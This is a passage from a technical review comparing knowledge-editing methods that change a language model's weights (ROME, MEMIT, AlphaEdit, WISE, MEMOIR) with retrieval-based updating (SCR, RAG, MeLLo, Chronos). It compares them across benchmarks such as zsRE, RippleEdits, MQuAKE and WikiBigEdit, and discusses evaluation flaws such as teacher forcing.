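| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

ROME, MEMIT and AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, also scored zero on every measure. The ranking was similar for the reasoning model after 100 edits. Its reliability was 90% with SCR, 46% with AlphaEdit, 38% with GRACE, 2% with WISE and zero with MEND.

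The low locality scores are less alarming than they look because the unedited model also scores low, with the unedited reasoning model reaching only 15.50%. The judge compared every answer with a reference answer, so locality here apparently measures how often the model answers unrelated questions correctly. If it measured agreement with the original model, both unedited models would score 100%. These small models didn't know most of the answers, which also explains how SCR can score higher than the unedited model.

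Ren and colleagues separately checked whether unrelated answers stayed the same word for word. After sequential editing, GRACE kept 100% of them, WISE 67%, SCR 46% and AlphaEdit 1%. SCR's retrieved text altered more than half of the answers. Many of these changes may have been harmless differences in wording, but some were harmful. On a second list, which contained counterfactual edits about popular Wikipedia subjects, SCR cut Llama 2's correct answers to unrelated questions from 29.7% to 11.6%. Llama 3.1 lost less than two percentage points. Storing edits outside the model leaves its weights unchanged, but unneeded text in the prompt can still make a weaker model lose correct answers.

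SCR's reliability also fell as its store grew, from 97% with ten edits to 84% with the full list. AlphaEdit's fell by about as much, from 83% to 69%. SCR probably declined because a larger store has more entries that can be mistaken for each other, and AlphaEdit probably declined because its later edits disturb the earlier ones.

On portability, measured by questions whose answers follow from the edit, AlphaEdit scored less than a fifth as much as SCR. This is the strongest evidence here against the common view that facts are easier to reason with when they are stored in a model's weights. A similar gap appears after a single edit, so the number of edits doesn't explain it. After one edit to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, portability was 7.7% for ROME, 10.7% for AdaLoRA and 47.8% for SCR. Reliability was 57.4%, 58.8% and 70.4%, respectively.

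General damage to the model doesn't explain the low portability either. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the reasoning model averaged 53.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 53.5% before editing, but portability was 7.6%. The model could still reason but rarely used the new facts when it did. ROME did cause general damage, lowering the same mathematics average to 50.7% after ten edits and to zero after 100.

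Ren and colleagues also gave the edited models SCR's retrieved text to see whether it would help. After 100 ROME edits, Llama 3.1 scored zero even with this text, so it had lost more than the edited facts. On the full list, AlphaEdit combined with SCR had a portability of 26.8%, well below the 46.4% of SCR alone, because changing the weights had made the model worse at using the text it was given.

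The results were similar for events, which each involve several connected facts. Ren and colleagues gave SCR the original description of each event but split the description into triples for the weight editors. On Llama 3.1, portability was 53.0% with SCR and 14.2% with AlphaEdit.

Some of the low scores for weight editors may come from their settings. Raising one of AlphaEdit's coefficients from 1 to 10 increased its reliability on Llama 3 from 37.2% to 66.7%. WISE scored only 3% on Llama 3.1 even after a single edit. Forgetting can't explain that score, because there were no earlier edits to forget. Instead, the side memory seems to have rarely taken effect. The gap between SCR and the best weight editor is too wide for settings alone to explain, but the scores of zero are weaker evidence of what a carefully tuned method could do.

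### Editing time and answering time

Answering speed is a reason to prefer weight changes. In Ren and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3.1, answering a question after an edit took 0.83 seconds with AlphaEdit and 1.67 seconds with SCR, which has to search its store and read a longer prompt. When the store grew from 100 facts to 1,000, SCR's answering time rose only to 1.75 seconds and its memory use stayed almost the same. AlphaEdit was slower at making the edit itself, which took 14.07 seconds, compared with practically no time for SCR.

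These figures give a break-even point. For $E$ edits and $Q$ questions, AlphaEdit takes less time in total when

$$14.07\,E + 0.83\,Q < 1.67\,Q, \qquad \text{that is, when } Q > 17\,E \text{ approximately}$$

SCR searches its store for every question, so the count includes questions that don't concern an edited fact. A busy public service passes 17 questions per edit almost at once, but someone who updates a private model daily and rarely uses it may not reach that number.

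### How teacher forcing inflated earlier results

WISE scored 77% on one zsRE test and 3% on another, partly because the two tests were scored differently. According to Ren and colleagues, WISE's evaluation and several others used teacher forcing, which supplies the correct answer during scoring. They argue that this leaks the answer into the test, and they cite *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) for the same criticism.

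Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens, and the edited model predicts each one correctly with probability $q$ when given the correct preceding tokens. Under teacher forcing with per-token credit, the average score is $q$. In free generation, the model must get every token right without being given the preceding ones, and it succeeds with probability $q^n$ if the chances are independent. With $q = 0.8$ and $n = 4$, the teacher-forced score is 80% and the free-generation score is 41%.

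Partial credit can also make an edit with no effect look like a modest success. Before any editing, Llama 2 already scored 36% on Wang and colleagues' zsRE questions. In the free-writing test, the chat version of the same model scored 2.5% on a similar list. In Wang and colleagues' test, GRACE's generalisation score after one edit was also 36%, so the edit may have had no effect on the answers to reworded questions.

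Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, scored the same WISE edits in both ways. He edited GPT-J with 147 CounterFact facts, and the standard software's check reported success on 141 of them, or 96%. When he searched the model's generated text for the new answer instead, the success rate was 67%. Singh attributes the gap to WISE's routing, which can fail to choose the side memory during generation.

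Teacher forcing also stops at the end of the expected answer, so it misses anything the model would have added. After the edit about Eteocles, the reasoning model began with the edit's target answer, "Dagobert?", but then wrote several paragraphs of conflicting reasoning and settled on Clovis I.

### When MEMIT breaks down

Published results for MEMIT conflict. Singh reports that MEMIT kept 100% retention and 100% locality on GPT-J throughout a sequential test in which ROME fell to zero by 25 edits. He concludes that weight editing isn't inherently unstable and that a method designed for many edits can avoid ROME's collapse.

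Three other tests found a collapse. The table gives MEMIT's reliability in percent on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The Llama 2 row comes from Wang and colleagues, the Llama 3 row from *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025), and the Llama 3.1 row from Ren and colleagues.

| Model | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 84 | 58 | 2 | – | 4 |
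| Llama 3 | 99 | 68 | 3 | – | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 79 | 74 | 73 (at 200) | 71 | 0 |

The results may differ because MEMIT works well for hundreds of edits and then fails abruptly, as the Llama 3.1 row suggests. A short test would miss the failure. *AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) reports a similarly abrupt change in the weights. Over a sequence of MEMIT edits to Llama 2, the norm of the edited matrix, a measure of its overall size, rose only from 117 to 122 in the first 100 edits, but reached 6,307 by 500 edits and 9,291 by 1,000. Singh doesn't give the number of edits at his last MEMIT checkpoint, so his result is compatible with a later collapse.

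The number of edits can't fully explain these results, though. MEMIT had already failed on Llama 3 after 100 edits but was still working on the closely related Llama 3.1 after 500. Ren and colleagues' own results are also inconsistent, since MEMIT was already at zero by 500 edits in their runs with SCR's retrieved text added. Batching helps a great deal. On Llama 2, the batch version of MEMIT still had 58% reliability after 3,000 edits. The choice of model matters too, since Fang and colleagues' batches of 100 worked far better on GPT-J, the model Singh used, than on Llama 3. MEMIT on GPT-J is a favourable case, and any claim that weight editing is stable should state the number of edits.

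### Newer weight editors

Newer methods try to stop edits from overwriting each other. Xu and colleagues propose KDE, which keeps WISE's side memory and also records the directions of the inputs from earlier edits. Before each new edit, KDE removes those directions from the gradient, so the edit has little effect on how the model responds to the earlier inputs. After 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama 2, KDE had 95% reliability, 86% generalisation and 94% locality.

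MEMOIR, the method of Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, gives each edit its own selection of weights. It adds a second matrix $W_m$, initially all zeros, beside one of the model's original matrices $W_0$. For an input $a$, the layer's output while learning an edit is

$$W_0\,a + W_m\,(M(a) \odot a)$$

Here $M(a)$ is a mask, a list of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists position by position. Wherever the mask has a zero, the matching column of $W_m$ receives no input, so training on this edit can't change it.

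MEMOIR builds the mask in three steps:

1. It averages the activations over all the tokens of the prompt and subtracts the average for 100 irrelevant prompts.
2. It marks the $k$ largest values. Prompts with similar meanings tend to have similar activations, so they get similar marks.
3. It moves the marks to other positions with a shuffle that is random but the same for every prompt. This steers the edits away from the features the model uses most heavily.

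MEMOIR also saves the mask of every edit. For each question, it computes a mask and finds the saved mask that overlaps with it most. If the overlap reaches a threshold, MEMOIR applies $W_m$ with the saved mask, so a reworded question uses the same columns as the original edit. Otherwise it switches $W_m$ off, and the layer behaves as it did before editing.

The selections are less separate than this may suggest. On Llama 3, each mask picks 4,096 of 14,336 columns, so after 1,000 edits the average column has taken part in

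$$1{,}000 \times \frac{4{,}096}{14{,}336} \approx 286$$

of them. MEMOIR spreads the interference out and doesn't eliminate it.

The results are still much better than those of earlier weight editors. The table gives Llama 3's scores on zsRE, in percent.

| Method | Reliability, 1,000 edits | Generalisation, 1,000 edits | Locality, 1,000 edits | Reliability, 15,000 edits | Generalisation, 15,000 edits | Locality, 15,000 edits |
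|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 84 | 77 | 56 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| WISE | 66 | 64 | 100 | 43 | 41 | 100 |
| GRACE | 100 | 37 | 100 | 99 | 28 | 100 |
| MEMOIR | 94 | 85 | 100 | 87 | 78 | 98 |

After 1,000 edits, MEMOIR's accuracy on the first 100 was still close to 90%, compared with 71% for AlphaEdit. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues used the same measures as the WISE experiments, so these scores may include the same partial credit. Ren and colleagues' free-writing comparison didn't include MEMOIR.

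These results show that edits stored in weights don't have to destroy each other within a few hundred steps. They don't support changing the model's own weights, as AlphaEdit does, since its reliability had already fallen to 2% at 7,000 edits. WISE, KDE and MEMOIR, the most durable weight editors, leave the original weights alone and add new ones. They have lasted by deciding for each question whether to use the added weights, an approach borrowed from external stores. MEMOIR searches a growing list of saved masks, much as SERAC searches its list of edits. When Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues removed that matching step, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 68%.

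### A perfect scope decision that gained nothing

Singh argues that the standard benchmarks can't measure how well a method makes this decision. To test the idea, he built INLAY, an external-memory method that stores each answer as a sequence of tokens. When INLAY determines that an edit applies, it raises the scores of those tokens until the model outputs them. For any question, INLAY can output the stored answer, let the model reason over retrieved text, or bypass the store.

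Singh ran all the available options on 1,689 questions from three benchmarks, including CounterFact, then compared two ways of choosing an option. One was a fixed rule to recite the stored answer where the benchmark supplies one in a usable form, and otherwise reason over the text. The other was a perfect router, which always picks an option that works if there is one. Both got 78.74% of the questions right. Ignoring the store gave the right answer only 19 times, and each time another option did too.

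The reason is that all these questions ask for the new answer. A model that ignores the store gives the old answer, which the benchmark marks wrong. Singh then deleted the relevant edit from the store for about half the questions, which made ignoring the store the right choice for them. With this change, the perfect router beat the fixed rule by 4.2 points, and on 52 questions ignoring the store was the only option that worked.

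His conclusion that current benchmarks cannot measure the scope decision holds only for reliability and generalisation, which depend on questions about the edited facts. CounterFact and zsRE tests usually also include locality questions, on which a method gains by leaving its edits unused. For example, MEMOIR lost 32 points without its matching step. Singh also reports that in a sequence of 400 edits to GPT-2 XL, a stricter rule for applying edits raised INLAY's locality from 57% to 100%.

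However, the locality questions are often too easy. Wang and colleagues took theirs from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, few of which are likely to resemble an edit. Questions about the same subject as an edit are much harder, as Chen and colleagues found with SERAC. A locality score of 100% on unrelated searches is therefore weak evidence that a method would leave the answer to "Who was prime minister in 2020?" unchanged after the Burnham edit.

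## Tests of whether an edit's consequences follow

In Ren and colleagues' comparison, AlphaEdit produced the new answer to most questions about the edited facts but rarely produced correct answers to questions that depended on the edits. Tests on two 2023 benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, had already found this gap in older weight editors. RippleEdits tests facts that should change and facts that should stay the same after a single edit. MQuAKE consists of multi-hop questions whose chains of facts include one or more edits.

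### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark from Wikidata, using 2,000 recently added facts and 2,000 counterfactual ones. One edit, which gives the musician Prince a new sibling named Nicholas Carminowe, is tested with six kinds of question.

| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
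|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition through the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Composition through another subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which other sibling does Prince have? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
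| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

Cohen and colleagues made one edit at a time. They counted only edits that had worked and questions whose underlying facts the model already knew, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. MEND, ROME and MEMIT answered an average of 38% to 66% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the type of edit. They did well on questions that used aliases, but on GPT-2 XL, ROME correctly answered only 26.5% of the logical-generalisation questions and about 38% of each kind of composition question.

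They also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They didn't run MEMIT on either model.

The two approaches also failed differently. In a sample of 200 failures on LLaMA for each approach, the model declined to answer in 71% of cases when the fact was in the prompt and in 45% after a ROME edit. It gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 18% of cases with the prompt and 34.5% with ROME. "Imagine that" presents the fact as a supposition, so these scores measure how well the model combines the fact with others, not whether it treats the fact as true.

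### Singh's matched comparison

Singh repeated the RippleEdits test with 100 edits, using the same subjects for every method and checking that each edit had taken effect. The table separates questions whose answers should change from those whose answers should stay the same, and the overall score gives the first group twice the weight. All figures are percentages.

| Method | GPT-J: should change | GPT-J: should stay | GPT-J: overall | Qwen2.5-7B: should change | Qwen2.5-7B: should stay | Qwen2.5-7B: overall |
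|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.6 | 17.0 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 37.2 | 15.2 |
| ROME | 16.6 | 6.3 | 13.1 | 16.5 | 10.7 | 14.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 17.0 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 20.6 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
| WISE | 47.7 | 7.3 | 34.3 | 5.1 | 32.5 | 14.2 |
| INLAY | 31.3 | 5.1 | 22.5 | 34.6 | 17.0 | 28.7 |
| RAG | 45.7 | 27.6 | 39.6 | 45.3 | 40.8 | 43.8 |

RAG had the highest overall score on both models, ahead of Singh's own INLAY. ROME and AlphaEdit got fewer than half as many consequences right as RAG, and they also damaged facts about the same subject that should not have changed. This contradicts the view that editing weights integrates new facts better than retrieval does, at least for these two methods.

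WISE on GPT-J is an exception, scoring about the same as RAG on consequences. A fact stored in added weights can therefore affect related answers. But WISE also changed many answers that should have stayed the same, and on Qwen2.5-7B it scored close to the unedited model, probably because its side memory was rarely active.

The comparison was slightly uneven because WISE accumulated its edits, while every other method handled one at a time. RAG therefore never had to find the right fact in a large store. Even with the fact available, it got fewer than half of the consequences right.

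### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses chains of two to four Wikidata facts and changes one or more facts in each chain. For example, Andrew Stanton created the film *WALL-E* and worked for Pixar, which has its headquarters in Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the film's creator, and another moves Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The edited model should then answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters.

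The dataset includes only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact. Each chain has three versions of its question, and a model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly. The table gives the results for GPT-J in percent, with each chain edited separately. The last column gives results for prompts that had the model write out its reasoning. The unedited model's scores are for the old answers.

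| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions, reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

A model edited with MEMIT nearly always answered direct questions about the new facts correctly, but it could seldom use those facts in a chain of reasoning. Zhong and colleagues concluded that methods like MEMIT were "hard coding" the facts instead of integrating them.

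Having the model write out its reasoning more than doubled ROME's score. Once the model has written an intermediate answer such as "James Watt", it can look up Watt's employer as if asked about him directly.

A second set of questions, MQuAKE-T, uses real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, mostly to who holds a political office. One edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as UK prime minister, so the correct answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse changes from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. ROME and MEMIT inserted every new fact, but the edited models answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly. When the models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy reached 11.3% with ROME and 38.2% with MEND, so they still missed most consequences of the edits even when the new facts were real.

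Early MQuAKE scores may be inaccurate when many edits are active at once. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that edits from different questions conflicted in the commonly used set of 3,000 examples, making 998 of the reference answers wrong. A method that retrieved the right edits could therefore be marked wrong. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024.

### Why one search often isn't enough

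Suppose a store contains a news report that Andy Burnham has become prime minister and an old profile that says he attended Cambridge. A search using the question "Which university did the British prime minister attend?" will probably retrieve the news report, but it may miss the profile, which doesn't call him prime minister. A search for "Burnham" would find the profile, but his name isn't in the question. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, says a single search fails on such questions because the system needs one answer before it knows what to look up next.

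One search can be enough if the model has already learned where Burnham studied. Otherwise the system has to split the question into two searches, first for the prime minister's name and then for the university Burnham attended.

MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues introduced together with MQuAKE, does this with a store of edits and an unchanged model:

1. The model writes the first subquestion and answers it from its own knowledge.
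2. A retriever finds the stored edit closest to the subquestion.
3. The model checks whether the edit contradicts its answer. If so, it adopts the edit's answer, and otherwise it keeps its own.
4. The model uses the result to write the next subquestion, and repeats the process until it can answer the original question.

With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the counterfactual questions correctly when only the edits for the current question were in place, while MEMIT with written reasoning answered 11.8%. With the edits for all 3,000 questions in place, MeLLo's score fell to 14.2% and MEMIT's to 5.4%. MeLLo scored higher with the stronger GPT-3.5, but its score still fell from 52.1% to 30.9%.

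On the real changes, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much less, from 91.1% to 85.5% as the store grew. Each question about a real change depends on only one edit, whereas a counterfactual question can depend on up to four, and missing any of them usually makes the answer wrong. If the system handles each step correctly 90% of the time and errors are independent, it gets all four steps right only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time.

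Singh's first version of his loop shows how much the model's existing knowledge matters. It answered only 5.0% of a sample of MQuAKE questions, compared with 22.5% for a single search, because it looked for every fact in the store of edits and stopped when it couldn't find one. Of the 354 chains he examined, 277 contained exactly one edit, so the remaining facts were only in the model. In the Burnham example, the loop would have found his name and then stopped, because nobody had stored an edit about his university.

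Singh then let the model answer from its own knowledge whenever the search found nothing, and accuracy on the same sample rose to 47.5%. MeLLo avoids this failure because it starts each step with the model's own answer. Accuracy rose ninefold without any change to the stored facts or the model's weights, so a retrieval system's low multi-hop score may reflect its search procedure more than where it keeps its facts.

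### Search agents in 2026

In some newer systems, the model decides what to search for next and when to stop. *MC-Search* (2026) tested this on questions that combine text and images. Two fixed rounds of retrieval worked better than one, and agents that chose how often to search did better than both.

However, multi-hop questions remain harder than single-hop ones. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about scientific papers published after the tested models' training cutoffs. The table gives Qwen2.5-72B's percentage accuracy on papers about artificial intelligence. EvoReasoner, the strongest method overall, combines text with a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) and reasons through subgoals. The difficult questions pass through entities with many links, which create more false leads.

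| Method | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Difficult multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with written reasoning | 25.2 | 25.9 | 23.8 |
| RAG with one search | 53.6 | 41.8 | 29.3 |
| EvoReasoner | 71.8 | 65.9 | 53.5 |

EvoReasoner scored nearly twice as high as RAG on the difficult questions, but it also scored higher on the single-hop questions, so the gap between the two kinds of question shrank only from 24 points to 18.

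*AgentHop* (2026) found a similar weakness in models newer than Qwen2.5-72B. It tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3 Flash, as agents that search through scientific papers and their citations. All 19 found a smaller share of the relevant papers when a question had two target papers than when it had one. GPT-5.4 tended to submit its answer early, sometimes before it had found both papers, while Gemini-3 Flash often kept reading after it had found what it needed.

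Some models now have more trouble finding the two papers than combining the facts in them. Gemma-4-31B did almost as well as the best proprietary models when it found both papers, but it often missed at least one. GPT-5.4 is older than GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may do better.

These benchmarks don't compare retrieval with weight editing, and tests of knowledge editing tend to use weaker models. *HyperPatch* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B for its MQuAKE tests. It is therefore still unclear how a current reasoning model with edited weights would compare with the same model using repeated searches.

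### Events that change many facts

News usually reports events, and one event can change several facts. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the invented example of Lionel Messi moving from Inter Miami to Inter Milan. The move changes his club and league, and it leaves Inter Miami without a known captain, so the correct answer to a question about the captain becomes "unknown". It may also affect Inter Milan's ticket revenue. The paper's benchmark, ELKEN, has 1,515 such events.

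SERAC scores close to 100% on single-fact edits, but with six base models it answered only 20% to 31% of ELKEN's factual questions correctly. It answered every factual question correctly for only 4% to 10% of events. Peng and colleagues used the base model itself as SERAC's counterfactual model, so the low scores can't be due to a weak counterfactual model. With GPT-4, SERAC answered 31.4% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 73.5% when GPT-4 always received the right event in its prompt. Most of this difference must come from SERAC's classifier, which often failed to recognise that a question depended on the event.

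Ordinary retrieval, which always supplies the closest event, reached 68.7% with GPT-4. But GPT-4 kept only 56.1% of its answers to unrelated factual questions with retrieval, compared with 80.6% with SERAC. SERAC preserves more answers partly because its classifier misses some consequences of the new event.

Even when given the right event, the models often failed questions that also required background knowledge, such as which league Inter Milan plays in. GPT-4 could recall 95.7% of these background facts when asked directly but correctly answered only 62.0% of the questions that needed them. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 82.2% and 23.3%.

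Peng and colleagues tested only one way of changing the weights, fine-tuning on the descriptions of the events. The three models they fine-tuned each answered fewer than 5% of the factual questions correctly. They left out ROME and MEMIT, which need a separate subject, relation and object for every edit.

### Weight edits that include their consequences

*K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) uses a knowledge graph to work out an edit's consequences in advance, then writes them into the weights as well. For example, after MEMIT edits a model to name Rishi Sunak as the UK prime minister, K-Edit finds in the graph that his wife is Akshata Murty. It then makes a second edit so that the model completes "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" with "Akshata Murty". The prompt leaves out Sunak's name, so the model has to connect the office with his wife.

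GPT-J answered 14.5% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions correctly after editing with K-Edit, compared with 8.1% after MEMIT alone. To test whether the model had just memorised the extra answers, Markowitz and colleagues left out the links that the test questions used. The score was still 11.5%, so about half of the gain remained when K-Edit hadn't written in those connections. This is some evidence that weight edits can integrate a fact more broadly, although the unedited model had answered 43.4% of the original questions correctly.

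The order of the edits mattered too. When K-Edit computed the original edits and the extra ones together, the score fell to 12.6%. Markowitz and colleagues suspect that the model still associated the office with Boris Johnson at that point, so the extra edits may have changed facts about Johnson's spouse instead.

K-Edit also creates more edits to maintain. A graph with 50 facts about a new prime minister could produce 50 extra edits, all of which would need replacing at the next change of government. A store needs only one new entry naming the prime minister, because the model or a further search can supply the rest.

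Other researchers have tried training on an explanation instead of a bare answer. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) edited medical facts into models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They found that using the model's own explanation of the correct answer improved performance by up to 11.3%.

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) takes a similar approach, training the model on what caused a fact to change. Its method, CODE, reached 85.3% accuracy on MQuAKE-T's multi-hop questions with Llama 3.1, far above the early weight editors. But the edits may account for only part of this accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B answered 60.8% of the two-hop questions correctly before any editing, probably because its training data included many of the "new" facts.

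## Tests with real facts and current events

Unlike counterfactual edits, most real updates don't contradict what the model learned in training. Real facts also vary naturally in difficulty, from the continent Krasnodar is in to the doctoral adviser of the medieval poet Omar Khayyám. There are enough of them to test hundreds of thousands of updates. Their drawback is that the model may give some of the right answers before the update.

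### WikiBigEdit

The largest such test is WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues' benchmark of half a million questions based on Wikidata. Their software compares successive snapshots of the database, keeps the facts that are new or changed, and has GPT-3.5 turn them into questions. The eight batches range from 26,790 to 121,754 question-answer pairs. Many of the facts are old but were only recently added to Wikidata. The software also discards any subject-relation pair with several answers, which may exclude offices whose successive holders Wikidata lists together. The benchmark may therefore contain fewer cases like Burnham replacing Starmer than one would expect from its source.

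Thede and colleagues updated Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and xGen, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one batch at a time. They compared three general methods:

- RAG stores every question with its answer. For each new question, it finds the two most similar stored questions and puts them in the prompt with their answers.
- LoRA trains a rank-4 module for ten passes over each batch and continues with the same module on the next batch.
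- Merged LoRA also trains on each batch, but then moves the model's weights only a quarter of the way towards the trained ones:

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.75\,w_{\text{old}} + 0.25\,w_{\text{trained}}$$

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight batches and then over the five models.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded | In a character's voice | Multi-hop | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
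| No update | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| RAG | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| LoRA | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| Merged LoRA | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 55.7 |

The models scored 45% before any update, but Thede and colleagues also list 82% of the questions as unsolved. The accuracy figures may therefore include partial credit, as they would under teacher forcing. If so, the differences between methods are more informative than the scores.

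RAG scored 97% on edited questions, which was almost guaranteed because its store contains the test questions. Its 26-point lead over merged LoRA on reworded questions is better evidence that it works. But on locality, which here too seems to measure correct answers, merged LoRA did better than RAG on four of the five models. RAG also roughly doubled the time to answer a question.

### How long the updates last

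Thede and colleagues also tested ROME, a revised version called R-ROME, MEMIT and WISE. On Llama 2, the accuracy of ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT fell almost to zero within about 250 edits. WISE matched RAG for nearly 500 edits, but by 10,000 edits, or about 2% of the benchmark, its accuracy had returned to its level before any edits. WISE showed the same pattern on Llama 3 and Mistral.

Making all 10,000 edits in one batch prevented MEMIT's collapse, but the edited model answered fewer of the questions correctly than the unedited one. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, MEMIT did well on the first batch and collapsed on later ones. A developer who has to add new facts every month will need more than one batch.

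Plain LoRA lasted much longer. It handled the first 100,000 or so updates fairly well, but its accuracy then fell to or below the starting level. The losses were worst on locality and multi-hop questions. Results differed greatly between models. On Mistral, LoRA averaged 29% on the edited questions, compared with 49% before any update. Increasing the rank to 64 made forgetting and instability worse.

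Merged LoRA learned more slowly than plain LoRA but overtook it after about 100,000 edits. It forgot very little, and later batches sometimes improved answers to questions from earlier batches. Giving the old and trained weights equal shares made learning faster at first but increased forgetting later, so taking only a small step toward the trained weights seems to protect earlier updates. The results suggest that a developer can keep adding facts to a model's weights for a long time, but merged LoRA still learned far fewer facts than RAG could look up.

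### Multi-hop questions and a growing store

RAG and merged LoRA were practically tied on multi-hop questions. RAG scored higher on all five models, but only by 0.2 to 2.6 points, and each method's scores varied much more than that from batch to batch. Plain LoRA did worse than not updating the model.

Even the improvement over the unedited models may have little to do with combining facts. RAG gained 8.5 points on multi-hop questions and 9.1 on locality questions, whose answers don't depend on the updates. Merged LoRA gained 7.3 and 10.7. The models may simply have learned the benchmark's answer style from the many short answers in the prompt or training data.

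RAG put both facts in the prompt for only 10% of the multi-hop questions. Searching step by step would probably have found both more often, but the models did little better with both facts than with only the first. LoRA has no retrieval step that could fail, so it should have done better than RAG on these questions if facts in the weights were easier to connect.

RAG also lost accuracy on older updates, although all of them were still in its store. It still retrieved the right entry when a question used exactly the stored wording. Reworded questions match their entries less closely, and by the end the store was about 19 times as large as after the first batch, so other entries were more likely to fill the two places in the prompt. Thede and colleagues describe this as a symptom of catastrophic forgetting, but it is easier to reverse than forgetting in the weights. Retrieving more entries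 improved accuracy on reworded questions, though the model took about three times as long with 100 entries as with one.

### When new facts hide old ones

RAG can also make a model answer incorrectly about the past. Liu, Cao and Li (*RAG or Learning?*, 2026) collected dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025 about topics that change often, such as company bosses and football transfers. They then asked questions about that period and earlier years. The table gives Llama 3.1's accuracy in percent. Chronos is their retrieval method.

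| Method | Facts from before 2024 | One new fact | New facts from several dates | New facts about several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| ROME | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| WISE | 47 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| LoRA | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 |
| RAG | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 |
| Chronos | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 |

LoRA came close to RAG on single new facts but was far behind when a question needed facts from several dates, such as who had been the world's richest person at any point in 2024. The results in the last column are less certain because, judging by the percentages, they come from only 59 questions.

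RAG and ROME did equally badly on older facts, for different reasons. ROME had damaged the model's weights, while RAG didn't change them but had nothing in its store from before 2024. For a question like "Who was the richest person in the world in March 2014?", RAG could only supply names from 2024 and 2025, and the model seems to have relied on these instead of recalling the correct answer, Bill Gates. The problem persisted with a stronger model, GPT-4o, whose score fell from 61% to 10%.

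Chronos considers dates when it searches and puts the results on a timeline. It also prompts the model to write down relevant earlier events from memory before answering. When Liu and colleagues removed this recall step, GPT-4o's accuracy on older facts fell from 64% to 6%. The old knowledge was therefore still in the weights, but the model needed to be prompted to recall it.

### Training on news articles

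*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first papers to directly compare RAG and fine-tuning on current events. GPT-4 wrote 910 four-option multiple-choice questions for the test, based on Wikipedia articles about US events from August to November 2023. Mistral 7B answered 48.1% of them correctly without an update, 50.4% after training on the articles and 87.5% with RAG. Llama 2 fell from 35.3% to 21.9% after the training, below the 25% expected from guessing.

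Ovadia and colleagues then also trained the models on ten paraphrases of each passage. This raised Mistral's accuracy to 58.8% and Llama 2's to 39.2%, and for every model tested, accuracy kept rising as the number of paraphrases increased. They concluded that a model needs to see a new fact repeated in many forms to learn it. RAG was still far more accurate, and it worked better with the original model than with a fine-tuned one. However, the test favored RAG, because GPT-4 had written every question from a passage in the store.

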